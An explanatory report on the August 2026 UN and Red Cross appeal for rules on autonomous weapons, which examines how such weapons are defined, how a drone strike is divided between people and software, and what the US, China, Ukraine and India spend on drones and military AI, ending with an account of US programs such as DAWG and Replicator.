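# Military AI programs of the United States, China, Ukraine and India at the time of the August 2026 UN warning on autonomous weapons

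## What did the UN, the Red Cross and WION say in August 2026?

On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly called for a treaty to regulate autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting people on their own. The Indian broadcaster WION reported alongside the warning that the United States, China, Ukraine and India were investing heavily in autonomous drones, smart missiles, battlefield surveillance and target identification.

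Guterres and Spoljaric wrote about one class of weapon, while WION's list covers much of what armies do with artificial intelligence. Judging whether WION was right requires distinguishing the two.

### The joint appeal

In the text, which the ICRC published in full, Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to open negotiations at once on a legally binding instrument containing both prohibitions and restrictions. Such an instrument is a treaty or protocol that, unlike a political declaration, obliges the states that join it. They argued that weapon technology had moved further ahead of the law since 2023, and that the use of such weapons would make it harder to establish who was responsible for errors and violations. They added that scientists and engineers who build these systems had themselves raised the alarm. They said states could act at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on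 Certain Conventional Weapons, in Geneva in November 2026.

That convention, the CCW, is a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held under it. Its parties decide by consensus, so one party can block a proposal that all the others support. In 2023, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that a small number of states had blocked progress, although most states in the discussions supported new rules.

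The discussions began in 2014, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), and government experts were due back in Geneva the week after the appeal. The question for November was still only whether to start negotiating, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026). On the eve of the conference, which ended on 21 November, some analysts doubted that the talks could keep pace with the weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026).

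Guterres and Spoljaric had made the same request before. The UN's disarmament office published it in a notice dated 5 October 2023, UNODA's *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023). The full text of that first call, ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, is more specific than the later one about what a treaty should contain. They wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and gave weapons controlled by machine-learning algorithms as an example. For all other autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on where, when and for how long a force may use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force. People would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

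They also acknowledged that the law of war already applies to every weapon, but wrote that without a specific agreement, states can disagree about how its general rules apply to autonomous weapons.

The 2023 call set 2026 as the deadline for states to conclude the negotiations, but by August 2026 the negotiations had not begun. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, a statement to a UN meeting in May 2025, Spoljaric (2025) said she saw some progress in the CCW's expert group. Fifteen months later, she and Guterres described significant progress toward a shared understanding of "human judgment and control", delegates' term for what people must still decide, limit and be able to stop when force is used. In their renewed appeal, they asked states to begin talks now and adopt a treaty urgently, but did not set a new deadline.

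### Prohibitions and restrictions, short of a full ban

The UN and the Red Cross called for international rules on autonomous weapons but stopped short of seeking a blanket ban, according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC unit for arms and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters which weapons should be prohibited. Larson's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that he named two kinds: weapons whose effects the operators cannot adequately anticipate, and weapons that directly target human beings. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions.

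Negotiators will have trouble with the word "directly." A drone that searches for trucks also kills drivers, but on a plain reading of Gisel's category the ban would not cover it, because its software is searching for a vehicle. The ban would cover a drone that searches for human shapes, even if everyone it found was a soldier.

Speaking for himself, Guterres has sounded more sweeping. "There is no place for lethal autonomous weapon systems in our world," he told a meeting in New York in May 2025, and UN News' *'Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant'* (2025) reported the speech as a call for a global ban. But in the same speech, he wanted international law to prohibit machines that take lives "without human control", so the scope of such a ban depends on what counts as control. Suppose an officer launches a weapon that may attack only armoured vehicles, inside a small area, for ten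 minutes. Governments will disagree about whether that is human control or whether the officer gave up control at launch.

### Whose list?

Guterres and Spoljaric named no countries in their appeal. They wrote of "today's conflicts" and a race toward greater autonomy, but did not identify the conflicts or who was in the race. WION chose the United States, China, Ukraine and India, as well as the four technologies.

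Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch gave a different list. UN News (2025) quoted her as saying that the United States was driving the investment in autonomous weapons and that Russia, China, Israel and South Korea were also major investors. Only the United States and China are on both lists.

WION's list of four heavy investors oddly omits Russia. *UN, Red Cross heads warn autonomous weapons poised to cross* (Louis, 2026) says the appeal came a day after media reports that Russia had used autonomous drones against Ukraine. One of these, in the New York Times, said a drone guided by an experimental AI system had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. WION's four are therefore better read as examples than as a ranking of the biggest investors. Investment figures can show whether each of the four belongs on the list.

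### What makes a weapon autonomous

At the UN's Geneva briefing on 25 August, Gisel gave the Red Cross definition of autonomous weapons as "weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human interventions" (UN Geneva, *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on autonomous weapons*). In military usage, "engage" means attack.

Under the definition, people still build the weapon, decide to use it and switch it on, but they do not choose the specific target or the moment of the strike.

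The definition also doesn't require a weapon to be intelligent. A warship gun that fires by itself at any object approaching fast enough on the right course meets the definition, and navies have had such guns for decades. Gisel said that weapons of this kind already exist, though their use directly against people was still unconfirmed, according to the experts Larson cited. Gisel was concerned about the move toward weapons controlled by AI so complex that operators may struggle to understand or anticipate what it will do.

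States have never agreed on a definition. UN News reported in mid-2025 that eleven years of discussion had not produced one, and the 2023 call qualifies its own with the phrase "generally understood as". The Red Cross wording is nevertheless close to what most writers use. Mathur (2024), an Indian air force officer writing for a military think tank in New Delhi, adopted a nearly identical definition. He contrasted "autonomous" with "automated", which he reserved for technology operated by a person in the loop. That usage is a little misleading, since the warship's gun is about as automated as a machine can be and has nobody in the loop while it fires. It is more useful to ask who selects the target, and when.

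By that test, a remotely flown drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot watches its camera from a distance and decides when to strike. Remote control is the ordinary case, and *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes a good example near Dobropillia in eastern Ukraine. Three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns killed five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. No Ukrainian infantry took part, and operators controlled all five machines throughout.

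A guided missile steers itself, but people normally choose its target. A pilot locks a heat-seeking missile onto an enemy aircraft, and planners give a cruise missile the coordinates of a bridge. Either missile may correct its course hundreds of times on the way without selecting a target. But if a crew fires a missile toward a stretch of sea with instructions to find and hit whatever matches the outline of a warship, the missile selects its target after launch and is an autonomous weapon for that shot.

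A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person gives the order to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It may run in a command post far from any weapon. Guterres listed such tools in a June 2025 report on military AI, which is summarised in *A debate moves from fiction to reality* by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. Armed forces have used AI to generate strike recommendations, which lets commanders work through more data much faster. Some systems keep databases that link people to armed groups, and if those records are biased or incomplete, the wrong person can end up on a target list and be killed.

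### One strike, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a drone unit has orders to stop supplies from reaching an enemy position after dark along eight kilometres of wooded road.

The unit first has to search. A pilot can fly the drone by hand and watch the video, or software can fly it from one map point to the next and keep the camera on the road. Detection means noticing something, such as a warm shape under the trees. Software can compare each video frame with the one before and mark what has changed, so a person doesn't have to watch an empty road for hours.

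Then a person or a program must identify the shape. A recognition program trained on many thousands of labelled pictures returns a label and a score, such as "military truck, 0.87". The score measures how closely the shape resembles the trucks in the training pictures. It doesn't indicate whether this truck is taking shells forward or bringing back wounded soldiers, whom the law of war protects.

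Suppose the camera has found two cars and a generator as well as the truck. The unit has one drone and must choose a target. Software can rank the four objects by military value or by the chance of a hit, and put the truck at the top of the screen.

Next, an officer has to check that the truck is a military objective, look for civilians nearby, weigh the harm they might suffer against the military gain, and decide whether to order the attack.

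The pilot can dive the drone into the truck by hand, or mark the truck on the screen and leave the last few hundred metres to terminal guidance. This is software that steers a drone or missile over the final stretch, usually to a target that a person has already marked. It is valuable where jamming cuts the radio link just before impact. The unit then has to assess the result, and software can help by comparing pictures from before and after the attack and reporting whether the truck was destroyed. If the software wrongly reports a miss, the unit sends a second drone, which may hit people who have come to help.

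The drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon as long as the officer approves the attack on this truck, even if software does nearly everything else in the strike. A weapon is autonomous if the officer approves earlier and in more general terms, even if no program weighs civilian harm the way the officer would. For example, before launch, the officer authorises an attack on any military truck on those eight kilometres within the next forty minutes. The unit then sends up a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself in hitting its target. Software on board picks the truck, because the officer approved only a kind of target.

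| Step | Remotely flown drone | Guided missile | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person, through the camera | Person, before launch | Software | Software |
| Detect | Person | Person, before launch | Software | Software |
| Identify | Person | Person, before launch | Software, with a person checking | Software |
| Choose | Person | Person, before launch | Software recommends, person decides | Software |
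| Approve | Person, for this target | Person, for this target | Person, for this target | Person, before launch, for a kind of target, an area and a time |
| Attack | Person steers | Software steers | A separate weapon | Software |
| Assess | Person | Person | Software or person | Software or person |

These are pure types. Real systems mix the columns, and a remotely flown drone with terminal guidance already sits between two of them.

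The Red Cross worries about what can change between approval and impact. Gisel told reporters that a soldier can surrender or be wounded, civilians can enter the area, or the weapon can meet a situation that nobody anticipated. Any of these could happen during forty minutes on a wooded road, and an officer who approved a category of target at the start has no chance to notice. The restrictions in the 2023 call address this problem. Limiting the drone to a shorter stretch of road and a shorter time makes such changes less likely, and a working radio link lets the officer call it back.

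Human approval can also become a formality. The UNRIC summary records a concern that people may defer too much to what the software recommends. An officer who has a few seconds for each truck and has seen the program get the last fifty right may approve the fifty-first without looking. On paper, this is still a decision-support system with a person in charge, so the definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't cover the problem. That is one reason the CCW delegates discuss judgement and control as well as autonomy.

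### WION's four categories, sorted

Battlefield surveillance is part of the search and detection steps and the assessment afterwards. A surveillance system is not a weapon, though the machine carrying the camera may be one. UNRIC's *UN addresses AI and the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that drones in current conflicts fly both reconnaissance and attack missions.

Target identification covers the identification step and often part of choosing the target. It is decision support when the result goes to a person who then decides.

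"Smart missile" has no fixed meaning. Most weapons called smart missiles are guided missiles steered by software, and only those that search for their own target after launch are autonomous weapon systems.

The remaining category, autonomous drones, seems the most likely to include the weapons that Guterres and Spoljaric had in mind, but "autonomous" may refer only to flying. A drone that takes off, follows a route and lands by itself is autonomous in an engineer's sense, but it is not an autonomous weapon if it waits for a pilot's order before striking. Swarms, groups of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves under one or a few operators, are harder to classify. The UNRIC explainer treats direct human control over a swarm as impossible. An operator can still set a swarm's task and limits, but approving each of forty simultaneous attacks would be much harder.

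Two of WION's four categories are not weapons, and only some of the systems in the other two are autonomous weapons. Surveillance and identification software is still relevant to the appeal. Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, told the August briefing that autonomous capabilities were becoming cheaper and easier to build into existing weapons. A recognition program written for an analyst's screen can, with some work, run on a chip inside a drone. Whether that drone is then an autonomous weapon may depend on a single setting that determines whether it waits for a person to confirm the target. That setting isn't visible in a photograph of the drone, and a budget line for recognition software funds both versions.

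## How much is each country spending?

Of WION's four countries, only the United States gave a budget figure specifically for autonomous warfare. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for a single drone and autonomy office, and by early December Congress had approved almost none of it. China, Ukraine and India publish defence totals and a few smaller figures for drones, innovation or AI, and outsiders have to estimate the rest.

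This section calls a sum "requested" when a government has asked its legislature for it, "approved" once the legislature has adopted it, and "estimated" when outsiders have calculated it.

### The American request

The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. More than $70 billion of that was for drones and anti-drone weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. Most of the drone money was to go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office the Pentagon set up in 2025 to succeed Replicator, a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones.

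The DAWG request totals $54.6 billion. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* splits it into $1 billion in the regular budget and $53.6 billion that would come from a separate, one-time bill. News reports that put the request at $53.6 billion count only the part that depended on that bill.

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, roughly 240 times the $225.9 million the office received the year before, in fiscal 2026. The request was about 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion total.

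The 240-fold increase is accurate but a little misleading, because it describes the budget of one office that started very small. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the whole department for fiscal 2026, and DAWG's share of that would have been tiny. The $53.6 billion is four times the department-wide figure, and few military programs of any size grow that much in a year. The comparison is rough, however, because the two figures may not cover the same things. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, described the $53.6 billion as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", and the earlier figure may not have included contested logistics, which means moving supplies under attack.

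It is also unclear how DAWG would have spent so much. Hurst called the group a "pathfinder" that tests companies' systems and gives them feedback, and said the armed services would run many of the programs themselves. The money was for research and development. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with Hurst, said such money can buy some equipment but typically not a large lot of one item. Linda Bilmes, who lectures on budgets at Harvard, later said the $1.5 trillion total had no grounding in military need (quoted in Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Her remark was about the whole budget rather than drones, but it is a reason not to assume that a request reflects a spending plan.

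### Reconciliation

About 98% of the DAWG request depended on reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster. The filibuster lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills by refusing to end debate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. The House and Senate must first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to write legislation within set amounts. Both chambers then vote on the resulting bill.

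The administration wanted $350 billion for defence this way, on top of $1.15 trillion through the annual process. DAWG accounted for about 15% of the $350 billion. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) also lists two smaller items, $47 billion for expanded munitions production and $17 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield.

Hurst gave reporters several reasons for using reconciliation: the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit the money, many of the items were one-time increases, and the process suited technology that was changing quickly. Breaking Defense called the choice a gamble because Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November and another reconciliation bill already looked unlikely.

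Republicans in the Senate objected to the method too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money gives industry a poor signal. A company deciding whether to build a drone factory wants to know that orders will continue in 2028 and 2029. The committee added that if Congress misses its budget deadline and passes a stopgap, that bill extends ordinary funding but not reconciliation money. It also disputed that reconciliation money is quick to use. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous package in 2025, the government had obligated, or legally committed, only half of the funds.

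### What Congress had done by 25 August

Four congressional committees handle the defence budget. The two armed services committees write an authorization bill, which sets policy and the amounts Congress may provide, and the two appropriations committees write the bill that provides the money. Three of the four had marked up the request by 11 August (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*). Senate appropriators did not have a draft ready until November.

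The House Appropriations Committee's FY27 defence appropriations bill included $1 billion for DAWG, the amount the Pentagon had requested in the regular budget. The committee passed the bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June, according to its notice *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). A summary from Rep. Ken Calvert, who chairs the committee's defence subcommittee, shows that the $1 billion was still in the bill after the vote.

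On 22 July the full House passed its authorization bill by 216 to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before in protest at the war with Iran. Neither bill could have provided the other $53.6 billion, which needed the reconciliation bill.

That bill faced doubts in the Senate from the start. In June, Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said it was "really not an option", and Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, said the Pentagon was taking a "terrible risk". Roll Call's *GOP budget blueprint adopted in House as Senate resists* (2026) reported that the House adopted a budget resolution on 22 July, by 216 votes to 214, but for a package of only $95 billion, mostly for the Iran war. Mesa put the defence part at $60 billion.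 DAWG's request alone would have used almost nine-tenths of that, leaving very little for the war.

Senate Republicans then put off their own resolution until the autumn, after a late-night meeting and a phone call with President Trump, according to Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026). When Guterres and Spoljaric made their appeal and WION published its list on 25 August, the Pentagon had requested $54.6 billion and one House committee had agreed to $1 billion, but neither amount had become law.

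In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on cheap drones if reconciliation failed (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Drones would then be a higher priority, even in a smaller budget. But Congress would have to agree to the cuts, and the companies that build conventional weapons have many defenders there.

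### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027, when Republicans will no longer be able to use reconciliation. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth therefore pressed for a vote before then. Hegseth called $350 billion the minimum (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). Senate Republicans could lose only three of their own votes. Rand Paul had vowed to oppose the bill, Josh Hawley was also against it, and the majority leader, John Thune, would not promise a majority (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*).

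Within a week the effort had more or less collapsed. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that many Republicans did not want to spend their last days in power adding to the national debt. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and that the defence total would probably end up closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 23 November 2026).

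Senate appropriators had meanwhile moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into their version of the regular budget, with a small part going to DAWG. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. That includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG, which the committee spread across the armed services. If this comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would have about $4 billion, roughly 7% of what the Pentagon requested for it and about 18 times what it had in 2026.

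The Senate bill is still far from becoming law. Its text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was a draft dated 15 November that the committee's members had not yet marked up. On 3 December Congress was negotiating another stopgap funding bill, because government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and the two parties had not agreed on a full-year defence budget. Rosenberg and Rainey reported that Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, put the chance of Congress approving even the $1.15 trillion regular request at "zero".

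Programs under a stopgap normally continue at about the previous year's rate, so DAWG would have roughly $226 million a year until Congress passes a full budget. Funding is also uncertain for the autonomous warfare command that Hegseth announced in the autumn, whose start-up money was also to come from the reconciliation bill, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

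The $54.6 billion figure therefore greatly overstates American spending on autonomous weapons. DAWG's spending in 2027 seems likely to fall between $1 billion and $4 billion. Total American spending on autonomy will be higher because the armed services also buy drones from their own budgets.

### China

China's legislature approved a defence budget of about 1.91 trillion yuan (about $275 billion at the market exchange rate) for 2026, 7% more than in 2025. The government does not publish separate figures for military AI, drones or autonomy.

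China rarely publishes even a basic breakdown of its defence budget. A 2019 defence white paper shows that equipment took about 41% of the budget in 2017. If that share still holds, China would spend about 780 billion yuan (about $110 billion) on military equipment of all kinds in 2026. Nobody outside the government can say how much of that goes to autonomous systems.

Outside estimates of China's military spending start from the official budget and add what it leaves out. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tries to measure every country's military spending by one definition, adds items such as the paramilitary People's Armed Police and research funded from other budgets. Its estimate for 2024 was $314 billion, about a third more than the official budget. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military gave a range of $330 billion to $450 billion. Mackenzie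 Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute estimated $711 billion for 2022, in part by adjusting for China's lower wages and prices. These estimates differ by more than India's whole defence budget, so they should be read with some caution.

Researchers have had to estimate China's military AI spending from contracts. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and extrapolated from them to estimate spending of more than $1.6 billion a year. The method is sensible, but it can only count contracts that the military makes public, and the most advanced weapons are probably in secret programs. The estimate is best treated as a minimum for 2020, and it is of little use for estimating spending in 2026.

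### Ukraine

Ukraine's parliament approved about 2.8 trillion hryvnias (roughly $66 billion) for defence and security in 2026, more than a quarter of the government's GDP forecast for that year. Most of the money pays for soldiers, ammunition and ordinary equipment.

A large share of Ukraine's procurement money goes to drones. In 2025 the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones for about 110 billion hryvnias ($2.6 billion). Pilots fly most of these drones remotely, so most of this money does not buy autonomous weapons, though some of it pays for terminal guidance.

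The state also funds development through Brave1, a government body set up in 2023 that gives grants to companies and small teams working on drones, electronic warfare equipment and military software. These grants are small compared with the purchasing budget. A team may need only a few hundred thousand dollars to get a guidance module working, and the army, a brigade or a charity can then buy the product in quantity.

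Ukraine's total is hard to calculate because some foreign aid passes through its budget and some arrives as finished weapons, so adding foreign pledges to the state budget would count part of the money twice. A coalition of countries led by Latvia and Britain pledged €2.75 billion for drones in 2025, and Denmark and others pay Ukrainian factories directly for weapons. In December 2025 the European Union's leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years, and the European Commission proposed reserving two-thirds for military needs. The US Senate Appropriations Committee's draft includes $750 million for military aid to Ukraine.

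Ukrainian charities have also used private donations to buy drones for the army since the first months of the full-scale war, and the defence budget does not include these purchases.

### India

India approved a defence budget of about 7.85 trillion rupees (roughly $85 billion) for 2026-27, an increase of about 15%. More than a fifth goes to military pensions. About 2.19 trillion rupees ($24 billion) is capital spending, which includes new weapons.

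India's defence ministry has set aside 1 billion rupees a year, about $11 million, for projects under its Defence AI Project Agency. The commitment is older than the 2026-27 budget, but it is the clearest figure for military AI that India has made public. At that rate, money labelled for AI is about one rupee in every 7,850 of the 2026-27 defence budget.

India also runs innovation funds for defence start-ups. The main one, Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), had a budget of about 5 billion rupees for the five years to March 2026. A related scheme for more advanced technologies, ADITI, had 7.5 billion rupees over three years. Both support drones and AI along with many other technologies, such as underwater sensors and communications equipment.

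None of this makes India a heavy investor in AI weapons. The case for including it has to rest on ordinary procurement, where the sums are much bigger. In June 2025, after its brief conflict with Pakistan, India announced emergency contracts for a mix of equipment including drones and loitering munitions. They were worth almost 20 billion rupees, about 20 times the annual AI earmark. Some of those weapons may contain software that recognises targets, but the contracts count as equipment, and India publishes no figure for the software.

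### Why a ranking would mislead

| Country | Total for defence | Nearest figure for drones, autonomy or AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.5 trillion for 2027 (requested) | $54.6 billion for DAWG in 2027 (requested); $1 billion in a House committee's bill and an additional $3 billion in a Senate draft (neither yet law) |
| China | 1.91 trillion yuan, about $275 billion, for 2026 (approved) | No published figure; more than $1.6 billion a year for AI (estimated from 2020 contracts) |
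| Ukraine | 2.8 trillion hryvnias, about $66 billion, for 2026 (approved) | About $2.6 billion for small attack drones in 2025 (planned by the defence ministry) |
| India | 7.85 trillion rupees, about $85 billion, for 2026-27 (approved) | About $11 million a year for AI projects (earmarked by the defence ministry) |

The four entries in the last column measure different things, so the column does not rank the countries' spending, even though the United States figure is thousands of times India's. For example, suppose all four armies buy the same weapon, a small attack drone with a terminal-guidance chip.

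Drones cost much less in Ukraine than in the United States. Ukraine's plan for 2025 works out at just under $600 per drone. The Pentagon set a price of about $5,000 for the first small attack drones in its Drone Dominance Program, which has to avoid Chinese parts and pay American wages. At those prices, $1 billion would buy about 1.7 million drones in Ukraine and 200,000 in the United States, so the United States would have to spend about eight times as much to buy the same number. The drones are not identical, however, and some American ones are probably better.

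Each country would then record the purchase differently. In the American request it could fall under "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", which also covers unarmed supply equipment. Ukraine would record it as a drone, along with millions of others that have no such chip. India would record it as army equipment, so it would add nothing to the AI total. If a foreign government or a charity bought the drone for Ukraine, it might not appear in Ukraine's budget.

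In China the purchase might not appear in any public record. The army could buy the drone under a secret contract, or a state-owned company could develop the chip with civilian research money and sell it to farmers as well as soldiers. An outsider adding up published contracts would miss it and conclude that China had spent less.

Converting spending at market exchange rates also makes American programs look larger relative to the others than they are, because American staff cost more. A software engineer in Bengaluru or Chengdu usually earns a fraction of what the same engineer would cost in California, and engineers are most of the cost of writing a target-recognition program. SIPRI's figures don't correct for this difference, but Eaglen's estimate for China does, which is one reason it is so much higher.

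The figures are good enough for rough judgements. The United States and China have far larger military budgets than the other two and can afford to develop every kind of system on WION's list. Ukraine spends a greater share of its economy on war than any of the others and has made drones central to its defence. India spends heavily on its armed forces, but little of that spending can be traced to autonomy.

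### Are these the right four?

Russia's military spending and use of drones make it even harder to defend a list of heavy investors that includes Ukraine but leaves out Russia. SIPRI estimated Russian military spending at $149 billion for 2024, against $86.1 billion for India and $64.7 billion for Ukraine. Russia publishes no usable figure for its spending on autonomy, but it builds attack drones in large numbers, uses them every day and, like Ukraine, has been adding automatic guidance to them to counter jamming.

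Israel's budget is smaller, at $46.5 billion in 2024 by SIPRI's estimate, but its industry has been selling autonomous weapons for decades. The Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1990s, searches for enemy radar signals and dives on the source without an operator choosing the target. China and India have bought it. Israel has a stronger claim than India to have developed the technology early and spread it.

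South Korea spent about $47.6 billion in 2024. Its low birth rate gives it an unusual reason to invest, because it has fewer young men to conscript to guard the border with North Korea. In the 2000s, a South Korean company developed a sentry gun for that border that could detect and track people, although the company said a human operator would decide whether to fire.

Neither WION nor Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch lists Turkey, though other observers often do. Turkey spent only about $25 billion on its military in 2024, but its companies sell armed drones worldwide, and the largest, Baykar, earned about $1.8 billion from exports that year. Foreign customers therefore pay for much of Turkey's drone development, and defence budgets do not include that money. A UN panel reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made loitering munition, the Kargu-2, was among the weapons used against retreating fighters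 in Libya in 2020, though the panel did not establish that the drone had chosen its own targets.

On spending alone, WION was right to list the United States and China. Ukraine belongs on the list because of the share of its resources it puts into drones. India's inclusion is doubtful, and if the list could have only four countries, it should have included Russia instead of India.

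## What is the United States building?

In August 2026 the United States was buying small attack drones by the tens of thousands, had just ordered its first uncrewed combat aircraft, and had used targeting software in its war with Iran. A person still chose the target in most of the systems it had bought or used. Software that lets one operator direct many drones at once could change that, but the Pentagon was still testing it.

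| Program | What the machine does | What a person does | Status on 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG's orchestration software | Divides a task among many drones | Sets the task and its limits | In testing |
| Drone Dominance attack drones | Some models steer themselves over the last stretch | Flies the drone and picks the target | Bought, 13,440 delivered |
| LUCAS attack drone | Flies a long way to a target and explodes | Chooses the target before launch | Bought, and probably used against Iran |
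| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Flies itself alongside crewed fighters | Assigns tasks and authorises weapons | Ordered, with prototypes flying |
| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | Finds its target among other ships | Chooses the target and the area before launch | In service |
| Drone boats | Steer and keep formation | Sets the course and watches | Mostly in testing |
| Maven Smart System | Detects objects and ranks weapons | Checks the detections and orders the strike | Used against Iran |

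### Replicator

The current drone programs grew out of Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced in August 2023. China builds ships and missiles faster than the United States, and Hicks hoped to offset that advantage with several thousand cheap air and sea drones within two years. She later put the cost at $1 billion over fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper asked the Pentagon how much it had awarded in contracts but got no answer.

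By the end of the two years, the military had received hundreds of drones rather than thousands. Defense One's commentary *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* describes what went wrong. The drones had persistent technical faults, worked poorly with the military's command systems, and cost too much and took too long to build in quantity. Some of the systems companies offered were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Replicator also had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from other programs, and Congress grew impatient because nobody could tell it what the drones would cost over their lifetime.

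Replicator also failed to get software that could command large groups of different drones. In a Pacific exercise called Project Kahuna, software from the defence company Anduril linked drones from several manufacturers, but the drones sometimes coordinated poorly once they were out of the operator's sight. Even with more money to buy drones, the program would still have needed a pilot for each one.

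People who worked on Replicator say it cut years off the usual buying process and that other Pentagon programs now buy drones the same way. That seems fair, though it is a much smaller achievement than the one Hicks announced. The Pentagon dissolved the program in late 2025, and DAWG absorbed it. A second phase, for weapons that shoot down drones, had gone to a new Army task force earlier that year.

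### DAWG and software for many drones

DAWG is prioritizing software. Breaking Defense reported that its staff have been testing company products that include "orchestration tools for autonomy". An orchestration tool is a program that turns one instruction from a person into separate jobs for many drones.

Suppose an officer wants forty drones to search a stretch of coast for missile launchers. With remote control, that takes forty pilots. With orchestration, the officer draws the area on a map and sets the limits, and the program gives each drone a strip to search. If the enemy shoots down a drone, the program divides that drone's strip among its neighbours. If a drone finds a launcher, the program can send the nearest armed drone toward it. The program could then wait for the officer to approve the attack. If it attacked without waiting for approval, the whole group would be an autonomous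 weapon system.

The Defense One commentary argues that human approval of each attack becomes mathematically impossible with thousands of drones, but that depends on how many attacks happen at once. If a thousand drones searched for an hour and found ten launchers, an officer would have several minutes to consider each attack, but would not have time to approve each one if all the drones reached an enemy fleet in the same minute.

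An early product of this approach pairs LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, with Hivemind, piloting software from Shield AI. LUCAS closely resembles Iran's Shahed-136 drone and costs about $35,000. In its simplest form, it flies to coordinates that a person has entered and explodes there. The Pentagon chose Shield AI to put Hivemind on LUCAS as a step toward software that will run on any cheap airframe.

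DroneXL (2026) reports that US forces first fired American-made one-way attack drones in combat at the start of the war with Iran, about a week before 6 March 2026. These were probably LUCAS drones. Their use shows that the airframe was ready for war, but it is weak evidence of whether Hivemind was, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without swarm software.

The Defense One commentary also doubts that DAWG has enough contracting officers, lawyers and program managers to spend $54.6 billion. Congress seems likely to give it far less, which would reduce the number of staff it needs.

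### Cheap attack drones

In October 2025 the arms-control writer Michael Klare described the Pentagon as pursuing a "high-low" approach, with vast numbers of disposable drones and a smaller number of expensive ones (Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement*). The Drone Dominance Program covers the low end. Congress had already funded it with about $1 billion in the 2025 reconciliation law, while most of DAWG's plans did not yet have funding.

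The program buys small one-way attack drones, mostly first-person-view (FPV) models. The pilot wears a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera and flies the drone into the target. West and Metz, who then led the program, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2026 that small one-way drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine (*The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

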